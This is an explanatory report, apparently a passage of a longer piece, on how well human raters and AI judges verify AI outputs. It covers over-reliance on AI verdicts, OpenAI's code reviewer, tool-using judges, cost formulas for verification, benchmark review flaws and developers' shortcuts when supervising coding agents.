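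| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Reasoning and verdicts greatly helped raters when the assistant was right and greatly hurt them when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent the harm. With evidence alone, raters improved when the assistant's verdict was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

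Search results without selected quotes made almost no difference (68.7%), which suggests the assistant's choice of quotes was the useful part. The debate group scored lowest, at 64.9%. Its members had twice as much text to read as anyone else, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides.

The harm from wrong verdicts with reasoning is well established (p < 0.001), but the overall benefit of evidence alone is less certain. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with a group that had no help. If none of them had made a difference, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.023 would have been roughly one in five. The evidence-only group also wasn't significantly more accurate than the group that saw reasoning and verdicts as well.

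In another experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. When the assistant was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

### What changed with practice

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 people. Their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Combining these votes with the assistant's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 89.3% for the earlier combination with unassisted raters.

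Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice. The researchers opened the new experiment to people who had taken part before, but compared it with unassisted ratings from the first experiment. A later round with practiced raters allows a fairer comparison:

| Who judged the doubtful sentences | Overall accuracy, with majority votes |
|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | 90.3% |
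| Raters with search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Raters with the full output, including verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer helped, and the full output lowered the accuracy of individual ratings on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Sending these sentences to people still worked better than using the assistant alone.

The researchers attribute the change to practice, which is reasonable, since unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The people who kept returning may also have been more able or interested to begin with. Either way, a developer can't assume that help which works for new raters will work for experienced ones, and may need to repeat the comparison as the raters improve.

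### Passages and explanations in 2023

An earlier experiment with a much weaker model found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people try to fool other players with statements based on Wikipedia. Half were true, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

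Five groups had 16 people each. The first group saw only the claim, and the second also saw ten passages that a search program had found in Wikipedia. The third saw the claim with an explanation from ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, of why it was true or false. The fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when that explanation was right and when it was wrong.

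| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people scored 73% with passages and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% with the claim alone. They needed about one minute per claim to read the explanation and two and a half to read the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who saw only the claim. They didn't spend longer on those claims, so they don't seem to have noticed the error.

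People given both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not do significantly better than people given only the passages. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw both scored 43%, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages, though this difference was not significant either.

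The opposing explanations made people less likely to follow a wrong answer but also less likely to accept a right one. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The explanation against it was that proposals for future missions counted as visits and that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. A careful reader could spot these errors, but other arguments for the wrong side were harder to recognize as wrong. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT's supporting explanation was simply that he ranked third.

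### Why a verdict affects raters differently from its evidence

ChatGPT based its explanations on the same ten passages that Si and colleagues gave people, so the explanations contained ChatGPT's interpretation of the passages but no new evidence. If ChatGPT misread a passage, people who had the passage could still find the right answer in it. People who had only the explanation could notice the error if they already knew the subject or if the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions were the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation.

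A simple calculation shows when a verdict will help. Suppose an assistant is right with probability $a$ and an unassisted rater with probability $h$. The rater copies the assistant's verdict in a fraction $f$ of cases, regardless of whether it is right, and otherwise judges as before. The rater's new accuracy is:

$$f a + (1 - f)h = h + f(a - h)$$

Copying a fraction $f$ of the assistant's verdicts changes a rater's accuracy by $f(a-h)$, where $a$ is the assistant's accuracy and $h$ is the rater's, so copying helps only if the assistant is more accurate. On the full set of sentences in the DeepMind study, the assistant scored 87.7% and the average rater 75.1%, so copying half of its verdicts would raise the rater's accuracy by 6.3 points. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the assistant scored 60.5% and the unassisted group 67.3%, so copying half would lower accuracy by 3.4 points.

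This is why developers can't choose the type of assistance without considering which sentences people will see. If the assistant handles every sentence it is confident about, raters see its verdicts only where those verdicts are least reliable.

The results for the group that saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts match what would happen if raters had copied about 51% of the right verdicts and 27% of the wrong ones. They could partly tell good advice from bad, which explains why their accuracy rose slightly instead of falling by several points. But the more they copied, the more their mistakes matched the assistant's, and the less a majority vote could correct them.

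Jain and colleagues point out a weakness in how they measured over-reliance. They sorted sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, but did not check its quotes or intermediate steps. An assistant may find the right page, quote the decisive sentence and then misread it, so that the quote helps the rater even though the verdict is wrong. The evidence-only group may have done well on wrong verdicts because the evidence was often good, and the study did not measure how well raters would resist misleading evidence. Measuring that would require labels for the quotes themselves, including whether the assistant had left out evidence for the other side.

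In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues showed 208 crowdworkers claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two source documents they could open. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI system's uncertainty. Participants named the documents as the most useful source of information whether or not they saw an explanation, but they used the documents less when they had one. The explanations did not increase over-reliance, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment.

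This doesn't contradict the DeepMind result, because the experiment tested what an explanation adds to a verdict. Every participant saw a verdict and a certainty score, and no group saw only evidence. Participants also answered a different question. In early trials, people asked whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI system, so Warren and colleagues instead asked participants to choose between using the AI system's verdict and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes. A rater who has to judge the claim itself may use the same screen differently.

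Evidence also has to be easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. A rating tool that shows the quotes on the screen removes the need to click.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Assistants can also run code. OpenAI introduced a critic called CriticGPT in 2024. The company's newer code reviewer, by comparison, deals with changes to whole software projects. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the newer reviewer works and what happened when developers used it.

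Earlier reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and sometimes a little surrounding code. This is fast but can hide serious problems. Suppose a programmer changes a function so that it returns a price in cents instead of dollars. The new lines look correct, but a billing page in another file still expects dollars and will charge customers a hundred times too much. A reviewer with access to all of the project's files can find that page, and one that can run the code can see the wrong charge.

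Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it run code. It found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the code change. Further training for code review improved the results again. The researchers added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The results came from people who judged the reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and these judgments are uncertain. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers hired for the evaluation found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. More than once, she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then discovered after an hour's work that it was right.

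### When to show a finding

A reviewer that reports every suspicion wastes people's time, and they may stop reading its comments. Trębacz and colleagues therefore aim for findings with a high value of:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

$C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct finding avoids, $C_{\text{verification}}$ is the cost of checking the finding, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the damage from a wrong one. The person pays the cost of checking in either case. A finding is worth showing if the total is positive, which happens when:

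$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

The table applies this to invented figures for a developer's time, in minutes. Each false alarm takes up 10 minutes in addition to the time spent checking it.

| Finding | Cost avoided | Time to check | Lowest probability worth showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bug, with an input that triggers it | 300 | 5 | 5% |
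| Serious bug, with no example | 300 | 60 | 23% |
| Minor bug | 30 | 15 | 63% |
| Typing error in a comment | 2 | 3 | Never |

The first two rows show one benefit of letting an assistant run code. If it gives the developer an input that triggers the bug, the developer can confirm the problem in five minutes instead of an hour. Because checking is faster, the assistant can report serious bugs that it is much less sure about. If it ran the code but reported only its conclusion, the developer would still need an hour to check it.

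The rule also means that the reviewer leaves out some real bugs. Suppose it finds ten possible minor bugs and gives each a 50% chance of being real. All ten fall below the 63% threshold, so it reports none of them, although about five are probably real. A clean review is therefore weaker evidence of bug-free code than a rater might think. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee, and Trębacz said in her talk that people had already begun to do so.

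The right balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms depends on what the review is for. When developers will read the comments, OpenAI accepts fewer findings to get fewer false alarms. When it trains models to write code, it prefers automatic checks that catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if they are oversensitive. A company collecting ratings for training could similarly set $C_{\text{saved}}$ higher, since the model may learn to repeat an error that raters miss.

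### What the 52.7% measures

When OpenAI's reviewer leaves a comment, the programmer changes the code in response 52.7% of the time. The figure is 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 53% for changes written by people. OpenAI also reports that more than 80% of reactions to the comments are positive and that the system was handling over 100,000 changes a day from outside the company by October 2025.

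These figures suggest that many comments are useful, but the 52.7% doesn't measure how often the reviewer is right. A programmer may accept a harmless but unnecessary suggestion, or ignore a correct one because the problem is too small to fix. The figure also leaves out bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI supplied all the numbers and reported no comparison with similar changes that the reviewer didn't check. It says fewer accepted changes now need bug fixes later, which would be better evidence, but gives no figure.

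Independent studies of other reviewers show how much such rates vary. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined about 54,700 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on 341 open-source Python projects. They classed roughly 71% of the comments as useful, but they included any comment that a person had marked as resolved, which people can do without changing the code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined review tools on GitHub and found that programmers new to a project acted on 16% of valid comments, while the most experienced contributors acted on only 3.3%. These rates come from different tools and count different things, so they can't be used to rank the reviewers.

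Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. The most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the programmer had written the code that way on purpose. Repository access can reduce wrong suggestions, but the programmer's intention may not appear in the files. Only about 7% of unresolved comments received a reply, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown.

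Another weakness of OpenAI's reviewer is that the same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so a misreading of the request may go unnoticed, as it may when a model writes its own tests. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems in code by Codex and in code by people, and say it remains similarly effective on both. In a test on known bugs, however, the reviewer's performance fell faster on model-written code when the researchers gave it less computation. The test contained only bugs that people had already identified, so it could not reveal the kinds of bugs that both people and the model miss.

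### AI judges with search and code

In some rating systems, an AI model operates the tool and gives the verdict, and no person sees the result. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, by Findeis, Weers and colleagues, tested such judges on several kinds of task. Each judge chose the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

The system first has a model choose which tools suit the answers. It can check facts with web searches, run code, or use code to check mathematics. It then runs the chosen tools on each answer and gives the results to a model that makes the final choice. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge instead.

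The table shows results for judges based on GPT-4o. With the simple prompt, the judge only had to pick the better answer. With the detailed prompt, it received longer instructions and wrote its own answer first.

| Task | Prompt for the ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
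| RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

Tools made the biggest difference in competition programming, where every ordinary judge did worse than chance. Each pair contained a correct solution from the benchmark and a failed one by GPT-4, and the judges tended to prefer GPT-4's. Findeis and colleagues suggest that models may favor text that resembles their own. Judges that could run the code did not show this preference. These pairs probably exaggerate how much tools usually help, because the wrong answer always came from a model closely related to the judges.

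The tools were less useful on 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Each judge had to choose between the correct answer and GPT-4o's wrong one. Judges with tools scored about 56%, and the ordinary judge with the detailed prompt beat them all. One possible reason is that a program can confirm the arithmetic in a solution that set up the problem wrongly, as a calculator did with the price of the jacket.

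On simple programming tasks, GPT-4-style judges already scored above 97%, and adding code execution lowered their scores by up to nine points. The researchers think that running the code may have introduced new errors. When a judge is nearly always right, a tool can correct few mistakes, so even a small number of new errors can lower the score.

Choosing the wrong tool can also lead to a bad verdict. Findeis and colleagues looked at 30 mistakes on general chat and safety tasks, for which they had not designed the tools. In nine cases, the system had picked an unsuitable tool. For some dangerous requests, for instance, it fact-checked both answers and preferred the more accurate one, although the better answer was the refusal. In 18 cases, including some of these nine, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. The overall loss on such tasks was under two percentage points, mostly because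 the system used the ordinary judge for 73.9% of them.

Giving GPT-4o access to search and a code interpreter, without the separate steps, did not noticeably improve its verdicts on any of the four datasets tested. With the detailed prompt, it often failed to give its verdict in a form the researchers' software could read. Current models are much better at using tools, so these results may no longer hold.

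The researchers' system also shows the final judge only the code tool's last conclusion, even though the tool may have written tests and run the program several times. If the tool misreads an error message, the final judge has no way to find out. The AI judges on BigCodeArena, by contrast, received the program's output and screenshots directly. Neither experiment compared how the same judge performs with the raw output and with another model's summary of it.

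## When a tool is worth the rater's time

Raw test output gives a rater more to check than a summary does, but reading it takes time that the rater could spend on other answers. A verification tool is worth using only if missing the extra errors it exposes would do more harm than spending the extra time.

### Where the time goes

The time a tool takes has five parts, and repeated use reduces some of them much more than others.

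| Part | Example | With repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Installing the libraries that programs need | One setup can serve a whole batch, so the cost per answer falls |
| Learning | Watching a tutorial | Each rater pays once, but every new rater pays again |
| Operating | Typing a query or an input | Falls with practice, and further if one button replaces several steps |
| Waiting | Watching a slow program finish | Practice doesn't help, but a developer can run the program in advance |
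| Interpreting | Deciding whether an error message matters | Falls least, because each answer brings a new result |

APEL's search for a small database can take several minutes, but it can finish before the rater starts work. Interpreting a tool's output is harder to do in advance, although a better display can help, as live programming did in one of the two tasks studied. It is uncertain how much practice speeds raters up. Rating times from successive rounds of DeepMind's fact-checking experiment don't show this, because the items differed from round to round.

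### The break-even rule

Suppose a share $p$ of the outputs are wrong. Raters catch a share $d_0$ of the errors without the tool and $d_1$ with it, and each missed error causes a loss $L$. The tool adds a cost $c$ to every output, plus a one-time cost $S$ for setup and learning, spread over $n$ outputs. It pays when:

$$p\,(d_1 - d_0)\,L > c + \frac{S}{n}$$

The left side is the average loss the tool prevents per output, and the right side is the tool's average cost. OpenAI's rule for showing a code reviewer's finding compares similar costs, but for one finding at a time.

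In an invented example, raters judge 1,000 answers, 200 of which are wrong. A tool raises the share of errors they catch from 60% to 85%, which is 50 more errors. It adds four minutes per answer and takes three hours to set up. At one dollar a minute, the extra time costs $4,000 and the setup $180, or $83.60 per additional error caught. The tool is therefore worth using if a missed error costs more than about $84.

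Now suppose the developer can pick out 500 answers of which 30% are wrong. The other 500 must then contain the remaining 50 errors.

| Where raters use the tool | Errors present | Extra errors caught | Extra cost | Break-even loss per missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 200 | 50 | $4,180 | $84 |
| The riskier 500 only | 150 | 37.5 | $2,180 | $58 |
| The other 500, with setup already paid for | 50 | 12.5 | $2,000 | $160 |

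A tool can be worth using on average even if it wastes time on many answers. If a missed error costs $100, using the tool on every answer produces a net gain of $820. Using it only on the riskier half gains $1,570, because checking the safer half costs $750 more than it saves.

Setup time matters little in a large batch. Without the three hours of setup, the break-even loss for all 1,000 answers would fall only from $84 to $80. In a batch of 50 answers with the same error rate, those three hours would raise it from $80 to $152.

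The loss per missed error is usually the hardest figure to estimate, because one wrong label in training data has no set price. Under the rule, the developer only has to decide whether the loss is above or below $84.

The detection rates are uncertain too, especially if they come from a small trial. Suppose one group of raters catches 60% of 40 errors without the tool, and another catches 85% of 40 errors with it. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 6 to 44 percentage points. For the 1,000 answers, the break-even loss could then be from about $48 to more than $300.

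The developer should also compare the tool with other uses of the same money. A second rater who reads each answer unaided would raise detection from 60% to 84% if the two raters missed errors independently ($1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$). This second reading costs less than the tool if it takes less than four minutes. But raters often miss the same errors, as the annotators in *SCCGBench* did, and a second reading then adds little.

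### Adding false alarms

A tool can also change how often raters flag correct answers. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the shares of right outputs that raters flag without and with the tool, and let $F$ be the cost of each false alarm. The rule becomes:

$$p\,(d_1 - d_0)\,L > c + \frac{S}{n} + (1-p)(f_1 - f_0)\,F$$

Suppose the tool raises false alarms from 5% to 8% of the 800 right answers, and each false alarm costs $20. The 24 extra false alarms add $480, which raises the break-even loss from $84 to $93. If the tool lowered false alarms to 2% instead, the break-even loss would fall to $74.

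Twenty dollars may be too little. If rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, the 24 extra false alarms offset nearly half the benefit of catching 50 more errors, and the break-even loss rises to $161. This is one reason to check a test suite for broken tests before giving raters its results.

### Five minutes for an exam question

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet, that outside experts wrote and other experts reviewed. Reviewers did not have to verify the full solution if this would take more than five minutes. The instructions asked them to check whether the answer was plausible, and estimated three to five minutes per review. Their scores mostly reflected a question's difficulty and suitability, though they could choose "unsure" if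 they doubted the answer.

The rule saved a great deal of time, since about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers and most needed graduate-level knowledge. But it excused reviewers from checking the questions that took longest to check, where errors are also easy to miss.

The way questions were selected probably also made errors more common. A question went to review only if leading AI models got it wrong, though one model could get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so questions with bad answers pass this filter easily. The platform logged over 70,000 attempts before review. If, for illustration, 5% of them involved a wrong official answer and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%.

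Several groups later spent longer on the questions:

- FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* connects this with the short reviews.
- Phan and colleagues audited two samples of 200 questions, revising or removing questions with similar faults after the first. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. For biology, chemistry and health, their estimate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.
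- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, combined expert reviews with repeated attempts by AI models. They approved 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

More than the 668 questions in the last result may have had correct answers, because many revisions fixed the explanation or the formatting. A benchmark score normally depends only on the question and the final answer. When a revision changed either of these, models scored 30–40 percentage points higher, which suggests that many of the original faults were serious. However, Zhai and colleagues also consulted models during the repairs, which may have favored answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

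Some faults could be found quickly. One question concerned a way of speeding up a language model, in which a draft model proposes each piece of text and a target model accepts it with probability $\min(1, P_{\text{target}}/P_{\text{draft}})$. The question was how often the target accepts if both models are the same. The two probabilities are then equal, so the target always accepts. The official answer was "not always", because of small rounding differences in the hardware. A reviewer who knew the formula could have found the problem in a minute.

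These audits can't show how many errors the five-minute rule caused, because no comparable set of questions had longer reviews from the start. But Phan and colleagues themselves call the rule a limitation, and responded by asking the public to report errors and having students fully solve a sample of the questions.

A better plan might have been to keep the short review and add an hour-long one for the 2,500 questions in the final set. That would have taken 2,500 hours, compared with 13,000 hours for all 13,000 questions. If 15.4% of the final questions had a fault, and an hour's work exposed 80% of the faults, reviewers would have spent an average of about eight hours per fault found. That would be too long for an ordinary rating but probably worthwhile for a benchmark that many companies use to compare models.

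### An hour for a comparison

OpenAI allowed far more time for GDPval, a benchmark of real work tasks from 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks, and had others from the same occupations judge the results. The graders saw the request, up to 17 reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, which they ranked, giving detailed reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average, while WebGPT's raters needed about 10 minutes to compare two answers and developers took 7.8 minutes to judge a pair of short programs.

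Spending an hour per comparison is easier to understand given that the tasks took professionals an average of seven hours to complete, but it still takes a lot of expert time. For each model, OpenAI collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. That comes to about 2,000 hours per model, or less if graders ranked several models' work at once.

Even so, the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably about taste, since graders also considered style, layout and relevance. A calculator or another half hour wouldn't resolve a disagreement about which of two slide decks looks better. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't test shorter grading times, so we don't know how much of the hour was necessary.

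OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which was faster and cheaper than the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which they agreed with each other, but the grader and the experts could still make different kinds of mistakes. OpenAI recommends human experts as the main method and doesn't offer automated results for every task.

A quick automated check could have saved the experts some of this work. Over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. The squares disappeared after a new prompt instructed the model to, among other things, convert its files to images and inspect them. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%. Other models sometimes failed to supply a promised file. A script can detect a missing file in a second, before an expert reads any of the reference material.

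### Developers' shortcuts

When checking takes too long, people find ways to do less of it. For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 experienced developers described how they supervise AI agents that write software. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews revealed four shortcuts in reviewing an agent's finished work:

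- Developers judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of changes for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with a language or library they didn't know.

Each shortcut replaces a slow check with a faster one. One developer said people could stop reading the code altogether, but only if they took full responsibility for reviewing the tests.

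Reviewing takes longer partly because developers didn't write the code. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" understanding a program just to change something like the font size. Repairs add to the work because an agent that fixes one fault may also change other parts of the program. If a full review takes 20 minutes and the developer repeats it after each of three rounds of repairs, reviewing takes 80 minutes in total. A tool that highlights the changes since the last version and reruns the old tests could save much of that time, though the developer would still have to consider how the changes affect the rest of the program.

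In some cases the developers adjusted their effort roughly in line with the break-even rule. They let agents work freely on prototypes, where a mistake does little harm, and reviewed code for large existing systems more strictly. One developer read and approved every line of such code.

Trusting the agent with unfamiliar material is risky because the developer's lack of knowledge makes checking slow and mistakes easy to miss. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go before releasing it, but hadn't known the language a month earlier and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

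The interviews show which shortcuts people use and why, but not how often they use them or how many errors result. The participants also had generous computing budgets and mostly gave agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, but don't claim that all of them are safe. Paid raters on a deadline have similar reasons to skim, so they may not check thoroughly even when a tool lets them.

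### Which check comes first

If one serious fault is enough to reject an output, the rater can stop as soon as a check finds one. The order of the checks then affects the average time. Suppose check A takes $c_A$ minutes and finds a fatal fault in a share $q_A$ of outputs, and check B takes $c_B$ minutes and finds one in a share $q_B$. If the faults are independent, doing A first takes an average of $c_A + (1-q_A)c_B$ minutes. Comparing this with the reverse order shows that A should come first when:

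$$\frac{q_A}{c_A} > \frac{q_B}{c_B}$$

The rater should therefore start with the check that finds the most fatal faults per minute. In this invented example, that is opening the file:

| Check | Time | Outputs with a fatal fault | Share found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file | 0.25 minutes | 5% | 20% |
| Run the supplied tests | 1 minute | 15% | 15% |
| Read closely and look up sources | 8 minutes | 20% | 2.5% |

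In this order, the average review takes about 7.7 minutes. In the reverse order it takes about 9.0, which adds nearly 22 hours over 1,000 outputs. The order saves no time if the rater has to record every fault, because every check is then necessary. The rater should also continue the review after an output passes the quick checks, since a file that opens may still contain wrong figures.

For the slower tools, the developer can apply the break-even rule to each output. The tool in the earlier example adds $4 of rater time and raises the detection rate by 25 percentage points. Ignoring setup and false alarms, it is worth using when the probability of an error times the loss from missing it exceeds $16 ($4 divided by 0.25). If a missed error costs $100, the tool is worth using on outputs with more than a 16% chance of being wrong. If a missed error costs $1,000, as a wrong drug dose might, the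 threshold is 1.6%.

Raters can estimate those probabilities from warning signs such as a failed quick check, disagreement between raters or low confidence from an AI assistant. In exam questions, Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or official answer, so confidence may help reviewers choose what to audit. Because all these signs miss some errors, raters should also give the full check to a random sample of the outputs that look safe, to estimate how many errors the signs miss.

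Which slow tool to use depends on the type of claim. A rater can search for a published date, recalculate an unpublished total, or run code on an input that would expose a suspected bug. None of these will help if two raters disagree only because one values brevity and the other detail. In that case, the developer has to decide which quality matters more.

### Preparing the tools in advance

A developer could give raters just an empty sandbox and a search engine, or could prepare the environment so that the program is already running, the test results are on the screen, a few revealing inputs are ready to try, and the relevant passages are open beside the claims. The prepared environment takes more work to set up, but raters spend less time on each answer.

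If eight more hours of setup cut the tool's extra time from four minutes per answer to two, the total cost for 1,000 answers would fall from $4,180 to $2,660, and the break-even loss would fall from $84 to $53. The extra setup costs $480 and saves $2 per answer, so it pays off after 240 answers. For a batch of 100, the empty sandbox would be cheaper.

*AgentHop* (2026), which tests AI agents on questions that require several linked scientific papers, used a prepared interface to review its questions. A guide written by GPT-5.4 split each question into claims and suggested which sections of the papers to check. Seven auditors reviewed 1,078 questions, taking a median of 88 seconds each. The median excludes 187 reviews that lasted more than five minutes, on the assumption that the auditor had left the keyboard, though some of those auditors may have been working on a hard question. Only one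 person reviewed each question, and no group worked without the guide, so the study measured how fast people worked but not how accurate they were.

*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that extracts the claims in a research paper and checks them against evidence, which can include running the paper's code. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience assessed 36 papers. Three different students reviewed each paper, one without help, one with a report from OpenAI's agent Codex and one with a report from FactReview.

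| Help | Known issues found per paper | Time per paper | Issues found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 minutes | 3.5 |
| Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 minutes | 12.6 |
| FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 minutes | 22.7 |

With FactReview, the students found more issues in about a quarter of the time. That time includes reading the report and checking its evidence, but not the time the system took to produce the report. The comparison is fair if only the reviewer's time matters, but someone still pays for the computing.

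The reviewers' speed may also reflect over-reliance on the report. In a separate part of the study, students and FactReview judged the same claims independently and agreed on their status only 61.5% of the time. A reviewer who accepts the report's judgments with little checking will be fast and may find many real issues, but will also repeat the system's mistakes. Counting the real issues found doesn't measure how many false ones the reviewers passed on.

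The comparison also doesn't show how many tools a rater can use well, because FactReview and Codex differed in many ways at once. A more direct test would randomly assign raters one, three or six tools, give them all the same outputs and total time, and count missed errors and false alarms against gold labels. Another group could have all six tools in a prepared environment that opens only the one suited to each item. If that group did better than the raters who chose for themselves, the difficulty would be in choosing and operating the tools, which better preparation could fix.
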